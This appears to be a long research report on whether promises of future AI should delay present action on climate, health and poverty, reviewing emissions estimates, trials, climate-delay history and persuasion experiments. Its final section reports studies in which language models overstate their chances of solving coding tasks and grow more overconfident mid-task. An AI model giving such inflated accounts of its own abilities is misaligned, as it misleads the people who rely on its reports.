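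Their method starts from the observation that new technologies spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. They rated each clean technology's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-step scale, and used data on earlier technologies to assign a market share to each of the 125 possible combinations of ratings. Then they judged which ratings AI would improve by 2035. They calculated the emissions saved from the resulting increase in market share and some direct gains in efficiency.

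| Sector | What the team expects AI to change | Saving in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind plants produce up to 20% more from the same capacity | 1.8 Gt |
| Meat and dairy | Alternative proteins reach a market share of 18–33%, or 27–50% in a highly ambitious case, instead of 8–14% | 0.9–3.0 Gt |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More people share vehicles, and electric ones get cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5–0.6 Gt |

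The savings total 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year, compared with an increase of 0.4 to 1.6 Gt from data centers. The team concludes that AI's savings in these sectors alone would more than offset the emissions from all its uses.

Almost the whole gap between the low and high totals comes from food. To reach the high figure, AI has to help make alternative proteins as cheap as every kind of meat and dairy product within ten years, and people have to switch to them for up to half of what they eat. Both are guesses, which the chart shows as a change of color. The power figure also looks generous for solar, because better forecasting can reduce the electricity that grids waste but can't increase the hours of sunlight.

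The team criticizes earlier estimates that Microsoft and Google produced with consultants, because those companies sell AI and did not disclose their full methods. The team's own data are not open either, and are held by Systemiq, a consulting and investment firm where six of the eight authors work. More importantly, the team's estimate leaves out rebound effects, such as people using more energy or travel when it gets cheaper, and any help that AI gives to polluting industries.

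The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, is more cautious. *AI and climate change*, part of the IEA's 2025 work on AI, estimates that emissions could be 1.4 Gt lower in 2035 if companies and households widely adopted existing AI applications. That reduction is three to four times what data centers would then emit, and it excludes any breakthroughs. The applications include software that finds a better fuel mix for a cement kiln, saving more than 2% of its energy, and software that heats and cools a building with about 10% less energy. Stern and colleagues expect a much larger reduction, at least 2.3 Gt from power and light vehicles alone, without counting food.

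The agency did not predict that this would happen. It saw "no momentum" that could ensure wide adoption and warned that the effect might be marginal. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's estimate that the savings would equal around 5% of energy-related emissions, "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change".

A year later, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) put the possible energy savings by 2035 at about 13.5 exajoules, or 3% of the roughly 450 the world uses today. It found that most successes so far were individual case studies. Energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the main obstacle. Smart meters, which supply the data that many applications need, make up only 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10–15% of its gas meters. Many utilities also earn a regulated return on what they build, so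 they prefer new power lines to software that would get more out of existing ones.

These obstacles are relevant to the energy minister's question because she could remove several of them by using her budget to pay for meters, open data and training.

### Whose AI, and for which industry?

Much public optimism comes from technology companies, and the evidence they offer is thin. *The AI Climate Hoax*, an analysis by Joshi that the group AlgorithmWatch presented in 2026, collected prominent claims that AI will benefit the climate. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Most of the claims concerned older, smaller kinds of AI, such as programs that forecast wind, although generative AI drives the growth in energy use. According to Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026), one of the campaign groups behind the analysis, Joshi found no case in which a consumer system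 such as ChatGPT was producing substantial, verifiable cuts in emissions.

Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) turned this into the headline that 74% of the 154 claims are "unproven". That figure seems to be the share that cited no academic research, and a claim can be true without a citation. The line between the two kinds of AI is also less sharp than Joshi suggests. The IEA notes that transformers, the design behind chatbots, have improved predictions of how materials behave, and that researchers increasingly use large language models in their work. Still, a user who hears that "AI" cuts emissions needs to know which kind is meant, because it is usually not the kind they are talking to.

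A different objection is that AI also helps people extract oil and gas. Will Alpine, Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev estimated this effect in a 2026 paper, also in npj Climate Action. According to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*, they collected data and forecasts on how much AI raises productivity in fossil fuels and in renewables, and fed these gains into a model of the world economy. When oil gets cheaper to produce, companies in the model produce more and customers burn more. The net result was an extra 0.47 to 1.8 Gt of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 1.2–4.8% of energy-related emissions in 2024. To cancel the effect, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas.

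The mechanism is plausible, and oil companies advertise it. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that AI could help them recover another 470 billion barrels from existing fields. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) adds that in the paper's 64 scenarios, emissions fell only where AI brought no productivity gain to fossil fuels. But the model doesn't include AI-assisted breakthroughs, such as fusion or batteries that store power for days. Michael Lazarus, a scientist who advised the team, said he did not know how anyone would anticipate and model those. After leaving Microsoft, the two Alpines founded a campaign against this use of AI, which they still run, so they too have a stake in the answer.

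Subtracting this 1.8 Gt from Stern's 5.4 Gt would be a mistake, because the Alpine figure already allows for some gains to renewables and covers different activities. The two papers show that whether AI raises or lowers emissions depends on what one counts. AI could also increase warming through economic growth. MIT Sloan reports a simulation in which AI raises world output by 25%, and expected warming in 2100 rises from 3.3°C to 3.6°C because a richer world uses more energy. The IEA expects a smaller near-term effect, with an AI boom adding 1–4% to energy demand in 2035, and thinks energy policy will matter much more.

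Andrew Beebe makes the optimists' case in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026). He concedes that four technology companies expect to spend $745 billion on data centers this year and that Google's emissions in 2024 were more than 50% higher than five years before. He answers with the contrail trial, a fair choice because it is one of the few benefits anyone has tested with a control group. Beebe stands to gain if people agree with him. He is an investor at Obvious Ventures, and Latitude Media's *AI-fueled geothermal and the edge of the possible* reports that he led a $30 million funding round for Zanskar, which uses AI to look for geothermal energy.

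The IEA and the Alpine paper both leave out breakthroughs, so their numbers are little help in judging a bet on one. That omission supports his side better than any of the present results do. AI has produced candidates for a breakthrough. Google DeepMind's GNoME system identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times the number science had found before, and some of them might make better batteries. But a chemist still has to make the crystal, and a company has to turn it into a battery that lasts ten years in a car.

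In climate policy, the main problem for clean electricity, leaks and contrails is that the world is slow to use the remedies it already has. Cheap carbon removal, fusion and meat grown from cells still need discoveries, and later models could make a much bigger difference there.

### Health: better screening and faster drug design

Medicine has produced the strongest evidence that AI already helps ordinary people. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each breast scan, as usual. For the other half, AI software scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. Scans with low scores then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

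In a screening trial, radiologists using AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut their reading workload by 44%. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, often because the earlier scan missed them. These were 12% less common with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result was enough to show that AI was not appreciably worse, which was the trial's aim. The trial has not shown that AI saves lives, and some of the extra cancers it finds might never have caused harm.

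Delivery was quick in this case because Sweden already had the clinics, scanners and invitation letters, and only had to add the software. AI also did nothing for women who didn't attend screening. So far, at least in breast cancer, AI has made screening appointments more useful, which matters for anyone who wants to skip bowel screening because of AI.

New drugs go through a longer process. Researchers choose a biological target, design a molecule that acts on it and test the molecule in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 trials then check safety in a small number of people, phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in large groups.

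AI has shortened the first steps of drug development. The company Insilico Medicine used it to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. The company says this took about 18 months, a stage that commonly takes several years. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a randomized phase 2a trial in 71 patients. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The result is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients and the trial's main aim was to check safety.

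Insilico announced the molecule in February 2021, and the trial paper came out in June 2025, so the early clinical stages took more than twice as long as the design. AI can help choose trial sites and patients, but it can't shorten the time needed to observe twelve weeks of treatment.

Another drug, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, has gone further. The drug company Takeda announced in December 2025 that it had succeeded in phase 3. The firms that discovered zasocitinib used software that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends on the definition.

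AI could still speed up medicine without shortening trials if fewer drugs failed. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% had passed phase 2, which tests whether the drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though the sample was small.

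Suppose that drugs normally pass the three phases of clinical trials with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 55%, so about 8% pass all three. If AI raised the phase 1 rate to 85% and the phase 2 rate to 40%, about 19% would pass, and the same number of candidates would produce more than twice as many medicines. So far the evidence for the phase 1 improvement is much stronger than for the phase 2 improvement. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but biologists still often don't know which target a drug should act on to cure the disease.

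### Poverty: help at the margins

Giving poor people money is already known to reduce poverty. The difficulty is raising the money and identifying who needs it, and AI has helped with the second. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo wanted to send cash to its poorest rural residents but had no register of who they were. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns of mobile phone use. Compared with the government's alternative of paying everyone in the poorest areas, the model reduced the number of eligible people wrongly left out by 4–21%.

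A full register of households would have done better still. The phone model wrongly excluded 9–35% more people than methods that rely on one. So AI was a good substitute for the register Togo didn't have, but it would have been a poor reason not to build one. AI also didn't increase the cash available.

Tutoring looks more promising, because good teaching is scarce and software is cheap to copy. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in Nigerian secondary schools, where students used a chatbot based on GPT-4 in after-school sessions for six weeks. The program raised their English scores by 0.23 standard deviations relative to students who weren't in it. This is a large effect for six weeks, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. But the students also got extra lessons and a teacher to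 guide them, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from the chatbot. Schools without electricity or computers also can't run the program.

Advice on its own has done less well. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya, giving some a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. After five months, the mentor had no average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well gained about 15%, while those who had been struggling, whom an anti-poverty program would most need to help, did about 8% worse.

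Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* found that the spread of AI is associated with progress on education and clean energy, and less consistently with progress on climate. But countries that adopt AI early tend to have better schools and grids anyway. None of this gives the malaria donor a reason to wait. Most of these gains came from adding AI to existing programs, and he could pay for the nets and for better targeting in the same year.

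### From present results to later models

Field results lag behind what AI can do because a careful trial takes years to run and publish, and AI improves a lot in that time. The Swedish trial enrolled its last women in 2022, and the students in Nigeria and shopkeepers in Kenya used GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models. An assistant that used these results to judge what AI can do now would underestimate it, and would underestimate later models even more.

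The delays outside the AI itself are a better guide, because they don't automatically shrink when the model improves. Even with a more capable model, dispatchers would still be too busy to look at its route, patients would still need twelve weeks of treatment, and a cash program would still have a fixed budget. If a remedy has to go through the same steps, the time they take now is a reasonable starting estimate.

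It is only a starting estimate, though, and an example from mathematics shows how badly a track record can mislead. Under a simple forecasting rule due to Laplace, the chance of a success next year after *n* years without one is 1/(*n* + 2). By the end of 2025 the Riemann hypothesis had been unsolved for 166 years, so the rule gave it a 0.6% chance of being solved in 2026. It was solved that November. The rule assumes that next year's attempts will resemble past ones, but AI was now being used to work on the problem.

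The same could happen with a battery material or a malaria vaccine, and no one could have predicted it from a long list of modest field results. Delivery can change suddenly too. If an airline made the contrail-avoiding route the default and dispatchers had to opt out, uptake might jump with a single software update. A vaccine that protects for life after one dose would need far fewer clinic visits than one that takes four doses. Regulators might even accept shorter trials if AI could reliably predict side effects, but they would first want to see its predictions confirmed in trials of ordinary length.

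## What promises of future technology do to present effort: history, surveys and experiments

Climate policy has relied on technologies that did not yet work at scale since at least the early 1990s, which makes it the best-documented case of deferral, although almost none of the promised technology was AI. Researchers who study the policy record tend to conclude that the promises did a lot of damage. Those who run experiments mostly find that hearing about a future remedy barely changes people's willingness to act. Both could be right, because a promise written into a government's plan can do harm without affecting people's willingness to act.

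### Thirty years of promised technology

In *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, McLaren and Markusson (2020) divide international climate policy into five phases, each with a new kind of target and new favorite technologies. One of these technologies, carbon capture and storage, catches carbon dioxide at a power plant and buries it. Another, bioenergy with carbon capture, does the same at a plant that burns wood or crops. Because wood and crops take their carbon out of the air as they grow, burying the gas should leave less of it in the atmosphere than before.

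| Phase | What people expected | What had come of it by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Nuclear power, energy efficiency, forests that absorb carbon | The UK finished only one more nuclear plant, and land use was releasing carbon on balance |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Efficiency, a switch from coal to gas, carbon capture | Gas mostly added to the world's capacity instead of replacing coal, and growth ate up much of the efficiency gain |
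| Copenhagen, 2009 | Carbon capture on fossil fuel plants, and early plans for bioenergy with capture | Negligible use |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | Bioenergy with capture, to pay back overspent carbon budgets | Negligible use |
| Paris, 2015 | More kinds of carbon removal, such as machines that filter the air | Still unproven |

The promises mattered most in the computer models that governments use to find cheap ways of meeting a target. These models discount future costs, so delaying an expense makes it look cheaper. Suppose a model includes a machine, not yet built, that will remove a ton of carbon dioxide in 2060 for $200. At a 5% discount rate over 35 years, that $200 counts as only $36 today. If the model limits only the final total, its plan will therefore use the later removal in place of any present cut that costs more than $36 a ton.

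According to McLaren and Markusson, once a technology is added to the models as a way to save money, governments tend to cut emissions less than they otherwise would. Emissions keep rising, and after some years the models can't meet the target without the technology. McLaren and Markusson expect the next addition to be solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere.

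The idea that new coal and gas plants could be "ready" for carbon capture made it easier to keep building them. The capture equipment was hardly ever added, and power plants run for decades.

McLaren and Markusson do not accuse the modelers of bad faith, and they accept that people may only see in hindsight that a promise caused delay. But their case has gaps. Nobody knows how much governments would have cut emissions without the promises, and a government that finds cuts unpopular can usually find another excuse. Their account of broken promises also leaves out solar power, which did far better than most people expected.

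### The 1996 case for waiting

The best-known scholarly argument for cutting emissions later is Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*. They took a long-term limit on carbon dioxide as given and looked for the cheapest way to stay under it. Tol (1998), in *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement*, sums up their four reasons for making most of the cuts later. Power plants last a long time, so scrapping them early wastes money. Technology will make the alternatives to fossil fuels cheaper. A later cost counts for less today. And carbon emitted earlier has longer to leave the atmosphere.

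*Stabilisation / Mitigation scenarios* explains that emissions on their paths follow business as usual for 10 to 30 years and then drop more steeply than they would have after an early start. The world did delay, and fossil fuel emissions rose from about 24 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 1996 to more than 37 billion in 2024, when they were still rising. Even the longest delay these paths allow is now running out, and the steep drop has not begun.

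It would be unfair to blame the paper for this, because most governments would have put off the cuts anyway. Tol points out that the first two reasons tell governments to postpone large emission cuts, but also to start preparing at once, mainly by developing cheap alternatives to fossil fuels. Yet rich countries let their public spending on energy research shrink through much of the 1980s and 1990s. Governments found the delay much easier to adopt than the preparation, so the record doesn't show that a well-prepared delay fails.

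World Resources Institute's *Climate Protection Policies* had warned that without an early policy signal, companies would keep directing their research at fossil fuels, which would delay the cheap alternatives that were supposed to justify waiting. Waiting would also leave the world with more equipment that depends on fossil fuels, which would make later emissions cuts more disruptive.

Tol's own objection is about who pays. In his model, leaving aside learning and the natural removal of carbon, the cost of the last ton cut rises at the discount rate on the cheapest path. If it rose faster, people could save money by moving some cuts earlier. In one of his examples, the discount rate is 30% a decade and income grows by 20% a decade. After fifty years, the last ton costs 3.7 times as much to cut, but people are only 2.5 times as rich. Cutting it therefore takes a share of their income about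 50% larger, and they have many more tons to cut.

The people who inherit a plan to wait and then act hard will also be free to change its target. Each generation has a good reason to loosen it, since the costs have gone up and most of the benefits still lie in the future. The plan therefore depends on later politicians accepting sacrifices that present ones refused. If a minister postpones cuts until AI makes them cheap, and AI makes them only a little cheaper, her successor will have to choose between making expensive cuts and loosening the target.

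Even when Tol required every generation to give up the same share of its income, the best path started with modest cuts and increased them as technology improved, so he was not arguing for immediate drastic cuts. In all of his examples, though, the best path included some cuts from the start.

### Solar power, where waiting would have looked clever

The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s, so people who bought early paid several times as much for the same electricity as those who waited. Germany bought early on a national scale. From 2000, a law guaranteed the owners of solar panels a high fixed price for their power for twenty years, and households paid for it through their electricity bills. The same money could have bought far more panels in 2020.

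But the early spending may be why the panels became cheap. Their price has dropped by about a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled. At that rate, a 90% fall takes about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase in that total, and somebody has to buy those panels while they are still expensive. German demand gave Chinese manufacturers a reason to build large factories, which make panels more cheaply.

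The pattern alone doesn't prove that early buyers brought the price of solar panels down, because people also buy more panels when the price falls. Better cells and cheaper silicon would have lowered prices somewhat even without subsidies. Still, it is hard to see why companies would have built such large factories without customers, so early buyers probably caused a good part of the fall.

Economists call this effect learning by doing, and Tol's model includes it. Early cuts make later ones cheaper, which is a reason to start early but also a reason to leave more of the work for later. In most of Tol's examples, the first reason outweighs the second and early effort goes up, but it goes down if he makes the learning strong enough.

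Waiting could also have been wise for one country but not for all of them. A small country could have waited in 2000, let Germany pay to bring down the price of solar panels, and bought cheap ones later. If every country had done so, cheap panels would have come much later. So when energy ministries in fifty countries ask the same model the same question, advice to let others go first can be right for each of them but bad for the group.

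AI progress differs from solar progress in that models will get better whether or not a minister builds any wind farms, so she can wait for an AI-designed battery without delaying its invention. But the battery will probably be expensive at first, as solar panels were, and somebody will then have to buy it at that price to bring the price down.

### What surveys say about optimists

In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) list twelve arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it, including technological optimism. One of their examples is the British health secretary Matt Hancock's remark that he had been told electric planes were on the horizon. They grant that such optimism is sometimes warranted and that people may hold it in good faith, but say it becomes a delaying argument when it comes with unsupported claims, such as that a breakthrough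 is imminent or that fast progress in renewables makes strict policies unnecessary.

The researchers drew the list from their own expertise and checked it against political testimony and news articles. It shows that people use these arguments, but not that the arguments work. *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay* (2023), a published reply, objected that the same argument can hinder or help climate action, depending on who makes it and why. In *Intent in climate delay discourses*, Lamb and Mattila (2025) looked for ways to distinguish an interest group that wants delay from a citizen with a legitimate concern. An AI assistant usually can't tell which of the two it is talking to, so it has to answer the argument on its merits.

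Surveys can at least show whether techno-optimists do less, and the results conflict. The preprint *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* used a sample of 23,395 people in the Netherlands. It estimates that being a techno-optimist makes someone 18.7% less likely (95% confidence interval 15.6% to 20.7%) to be willing to give 1% of their monthly household income to address climate change. The effect was much smaller among people on the political right, few of whom were willing to give in the first place.

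Scientists show a similar pattern. *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions* reports a survey of 9,199 scientists in 115 countries. Those who believed that technology would largely solve the problems caused by climate change were 28% less likely to take civic action on climate and 20% less likely to make big changes in how they live. Some of them may be contributing through their work instead. The belief was most common in the natural and applied sciences, and an engineer who works on batteries might feel little need to join a climate march.

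An American survey found the opposite. In *Beyond denial*, Rhodes and Kulin (2026) asked a representative sample of 1,580 people about the twelve arguments on Lamb's list. In a DeSmog article, *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), they reported that most respondents were technological optimists and that these people were more likely to support climate policy. They suggest that optimists may see public investment as the way to get the technology. The argument most strongly associated with low support was that other countries should act first.

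The findings probably conflict partly because the surveys measured different beliefs. The Dutch optimists thought innovation alone was enough, while the American ones thought it would play a central part, which is compatible with also wanting a carbon tax. The surveys also measured different outcomes, and supporting a government policy is a smaller sacrifice for a respondent than giving up 1% of their income.

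Another possible reason has to do with cause and effect. The American result is a correlation, while the Dutch one comes from a structural causal model. To build such a model, researchers first draw a diagram of which things cause which, and then use it to decide what to adjust for. The same data can give opposite answers under different diagrams, as an invented survey of 200 people shows:

| | Optimists who support climate policy | Others who support it |
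|---|---|---|
| 100 people worried about the climate | 60 of 80 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| 100 people not worried | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 80 (25%) |
| All 200 | 62 of 100 (62%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Overall, optimists are 24 points more likely to support the policy, but they are 15 points less likely to support it among both the worried and the unworried. If worry comes first and leads people both to hope for technology and to support policy, one should compare people who are equally worried, and optimism lowers support. But optimism may come first, by letting people who think the problem is solvable bear to worry about it. Then the extra worry is part of optimism's effect, adjusting for worry would hide that part, and optimism raises support.

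We can't tell from the numbers which diagram is right. People who don't want to pay may also adopt optimism because it is convenient, in which case changing the belief would not change what they give. A sample of 23,395 makes an estimate more precise but doesn't rule this out. To find out whether a promise changes behavior, researchers have to give the promise to some people at random and withhold it from others.

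### What happens when people hear the promise

Most such experiments concern carbon removal and solar geoengineering, because scientists have worried for decades about moral hazard in both. In the largest, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements for a big American environmental group. Some advertisements were about cutting emissions, and others were about one of the two technologies. They then counted how many people "liked" the group or signed up for its newsletter.

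In the first round, 171,607 people saw an advertisement and 1.88% of them liked the group. Calling solar geoengineering part of a "sensible" or "rational" climate policy made no significant difference in any of the four audiences. Responses differed clearly only when the advertisement attacked geoengineering as an oil industry excuse, and even these differences seem to come from how people felt about the version without geoengineering.

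The newsletter round is less reassuring than the paper's title. Among liberals, 2.06% signed up after an advertisement about cutting emissions. The rate was 36% to 57% lower, at 0.89% to 1.32%, after advertisements that mentioned carbon removal or geoengineering. Moderates reacted similarly, and conservatives showed no significant difference.

However, moral hazard may not explain this result. Some of the advertisements warned readers not to let the technology distract them from cutting emissions, and these did no better overall than those that presented it as a substitute. An unfamiliar technology may simply be a less appealing reason to sign up for a newsletter. Liking a page or joining a mailing list is also very different from paying a carbon tax.

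In a preregistered survey experiment in April 2024, some of the 2,509 American respondents read a balanced description of solar geoengineering, including its risks. The description did not significantly change support for cutting emissions. When respondents also read a message about the need for such cuts, their support was 0.05 standard deviations higher than with no message, a difference that could easily be chance. But the description reduced the belief that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts (by 0.14 standard deviations) and increased the fear of having to rely on untested and harmful technology (by 0.20).

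How a technology is described seems to matter more than the topic itself. An earlier experiment by Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues, cited by Merk and Wagner, found that Americans became less supportive of cutting emissions after reading a very optimistic account of a technology, which suggested that little more would need to be done. A more moderate account of the same technology had no such effect. An assistant that overstates what future AI will do would be giving the very optimistic kind of account.

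The prospect of future AI may tempt people to put off present effort more than geoengineering does, because it sounds less alarming. Hearing about a plan to spray acid into the sky can remind people how bad climate change is. In an early German experiment with about 650 people, those who learned about such spraying did more to offset their emissions. The promise of an AI that designs better batteries or cures cancer may lack this protective effect.

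The closest evidence on AI comes from a preregistered experiment in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025). In it, 2,142 Americans read a message about either AI's benefits for the environment or its energy use, or read nothing. All the outcomes below use a scale from −100 to 100, and the figures are differences from the group that read nothing.

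| Outcome | After the positive message | After the negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Plans to use AI chatbots more | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

A single paragraph therefore changed beliefs a lot and policy views less. According to the paper's abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but that effect was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). Citing a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.

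The experiment did not measure whether people would put off other climate work, so it offers only indirect evidence about deferral. The positive message was about software for buildings, but it made people 8 points more willing to pay for a chatbot. Readers evidently treat "AI" as one thing, so praise for one kind can raise confidence in another, such as ChatGPT. People who read either message rated themselves less well informed about AI and the environment than those who read nothing, which suggests that many had not thought much about the subject before and so held beliefs that are easy to change.

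### Conversations with chatbots

A conversation with a chatbot might persuade people more than a paragraph, because the chatbot can respond to what each person says. For *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,201 Americans who were already alarmed about climate change. One group talked to a version of GPT-4.1 that was given facts about the effects of various climate actions and told to tailor its advice. A second group talked to ordinary GPT-4.1, a third searched the web and a fourth did neither. The chats lasted about six minutes.

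Afterwards everyone ranked 14 actions, such as recycling and living without a car, by how much they reduce emissions. People who had used the tailored chatbot were off by an average of 4.01 places per action, compared with 4.26 for people who had done nothing (an effect of 0.23 standard deviations). A random order would give an average error of about 4.6 places, so all the groups still knew rather little. The tailored chatbot was not significantly better than a web search.

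It had a larger effect on people's intention to take effective actions, which was 0.22 standard deviations higher than after a web search. Compared with doing nothing, the difference was 0.18, which fell just short of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Their data give little support for their suggestion that even ordinary chatbots can motivate people. On a five-point scale, the average intention was 3.43 after a chat with ordinary GPT-4.1 and 3.40 with no chat.

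None of the conversations changed support for climate policy. Support averaged about 85 out of 100 in every group, so it had little room to rise but plenty to fall. A chatbot telling participants that AI would soon fix the climate might have had a larger effect, but the experiment didn't test that.

Remshard and colleagues measured everything straight after the chat, so their experiment doesn't show how long the effects last. On that question, they cite two earlier experiments in which people talked to ChatGPT about their doubts about climate change. Czarnek and colleagues found that about 36% of the effect remained after a month, so if it faded at a steady rate, half had gone after about three weeks. Hornsey and colleagues found that the effect had vanished after two weeks.

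### How much harm a careless answer could do

One overoptimistic answer would probably have little effect on most people who ask out of curiosity. The effects on willingness to act are small in most of these experiments, and the persuasion fades within weeks. The harm would come mainly from decisions people make before it fades, such as skipping a screening appointment that is only days away.

A small average effect can also matter when the stakes are high. Suppose 10% of people would skip their screening anyway, and a careless answer weakens everyone's intention to go by 0.2 standard deviations, about as much as the tailored chatbot strengthened intentions in the experiment by Remshard and colleagues. If intentions follow a bell curve, about 14% would skip it, or four more people in every hundred. The true increase would probably be smaller, because people often don't do what they intend,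 but even a much smaller one would matter to a doctor.

The energy minister's case is different because her budget will still be in force after she has forgotten the conversation. The history of carbon capture suggests that the greatest danger is an assumption that gets into a plan and stays there. A civil servant might ask an assistant to draft a forecast, and the assistant might add a line for the emissions that AI will save by 2035. If the ministry then trims other programs to match, the promised savings will have replaced real cuts, even if nobody at the ministry is optimistic about AI.

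Leaving out a condition can be enough to cause this. The positive message in the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues said that AI could lower energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050 if policy stays as it is. Together with efficiency policies and clean electricity, AI could help cut the buildings' carbon emissions by up to 90%. An assistant that gave only the 90% figure would make AI look like a reason to drop the policies that figure depends on.

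Careless pessimism can also do harm. If Rhodes and Kulin are right that many people support climate policy because they expect it to produce new technology, telling them that technology won't help could weaken their support. The negative message about AI's energy use also made people plan to use chatbots less, and some of them might have found chatbots useful.

An assistant could help by explaining the basic physics of climate change, because a careless answer can be accurate about AI and still leave a mistake about the climate uncorrected. In an experiment that openDemocracy describes, two-thirds of the subjects thought that global temperature responds immediately to a change in emissions. Even more believed that holding emissions near their current rate would stabilize the climate, though carbon dioxide would keep building up. Someone who believes this would see little harm in waiting for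 AI, since they would expect to be able to stop the warming whenever the better technology arrived.

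## Can models judge their own abilities and those of later models?

An assistant has to forecast what later models will do before it can tell the minister or the donor anything useful. Models have usually been too optimistic even when researchers asked them to predict how they would do on a programming problem in front of them, which should be easier.

### Predicting success before trying

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In the first, they asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming problems before trying it. The prompt warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Every model still predicted more successes than it achieved. Most gave somewhat higher estimates to the problems they could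 solve than to those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, although Claude models improved as they became more capable.

In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row, which paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. After each job, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded, and they instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

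Some models learned from this. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers as before and roughly broke even. But every model's average estimate stayed above 50%, even after it had failed at half the jobs it had seen. The models that earned more did so mainly by turning down more work, and got only slightly better at picking the right jobs.

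The models' decisions were close to rational, given their own estimates. They accepted a job when the stated chance of success was high enough and refused it otherwise, with some risk aversion. The problem was that the estimates were inaccurate. If a model estimates its chance of success at 70% when it is really 40%, it accepts a job that would earn 40 cents on average by its estimate but actually loses 20 cents on average.

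Advice about waiting for AI could go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example of a $200m project, a one-year delay is worthwhile if AI has at least a 28% chance of providing a much cheaper remedy. An assistant that puts the chance at 50% when the evidence supports 20% would recommend the delay, and the minister could check every line of its reasoning without finding the mistake unless she asked where the 50% came from.

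In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 real software repairs, with up to 70 steps for each, and gave a new estimate after every step. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of them, became much less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence also rose gradually on the repairs they were going to fail. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

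### Overconfidence about hard questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers but were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones, which matters more here than the average gap.

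To measure the pattern, the team built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached, then guesses the age at death. It also estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compare this estimate with the correct probability from American life tables. The models were overconfident about being within one year, estimating a 34.2% chance when the true figure was 9.6%. They were underconfident about being within twenty years, estimating 80.5% when the true figure was 92.0%.

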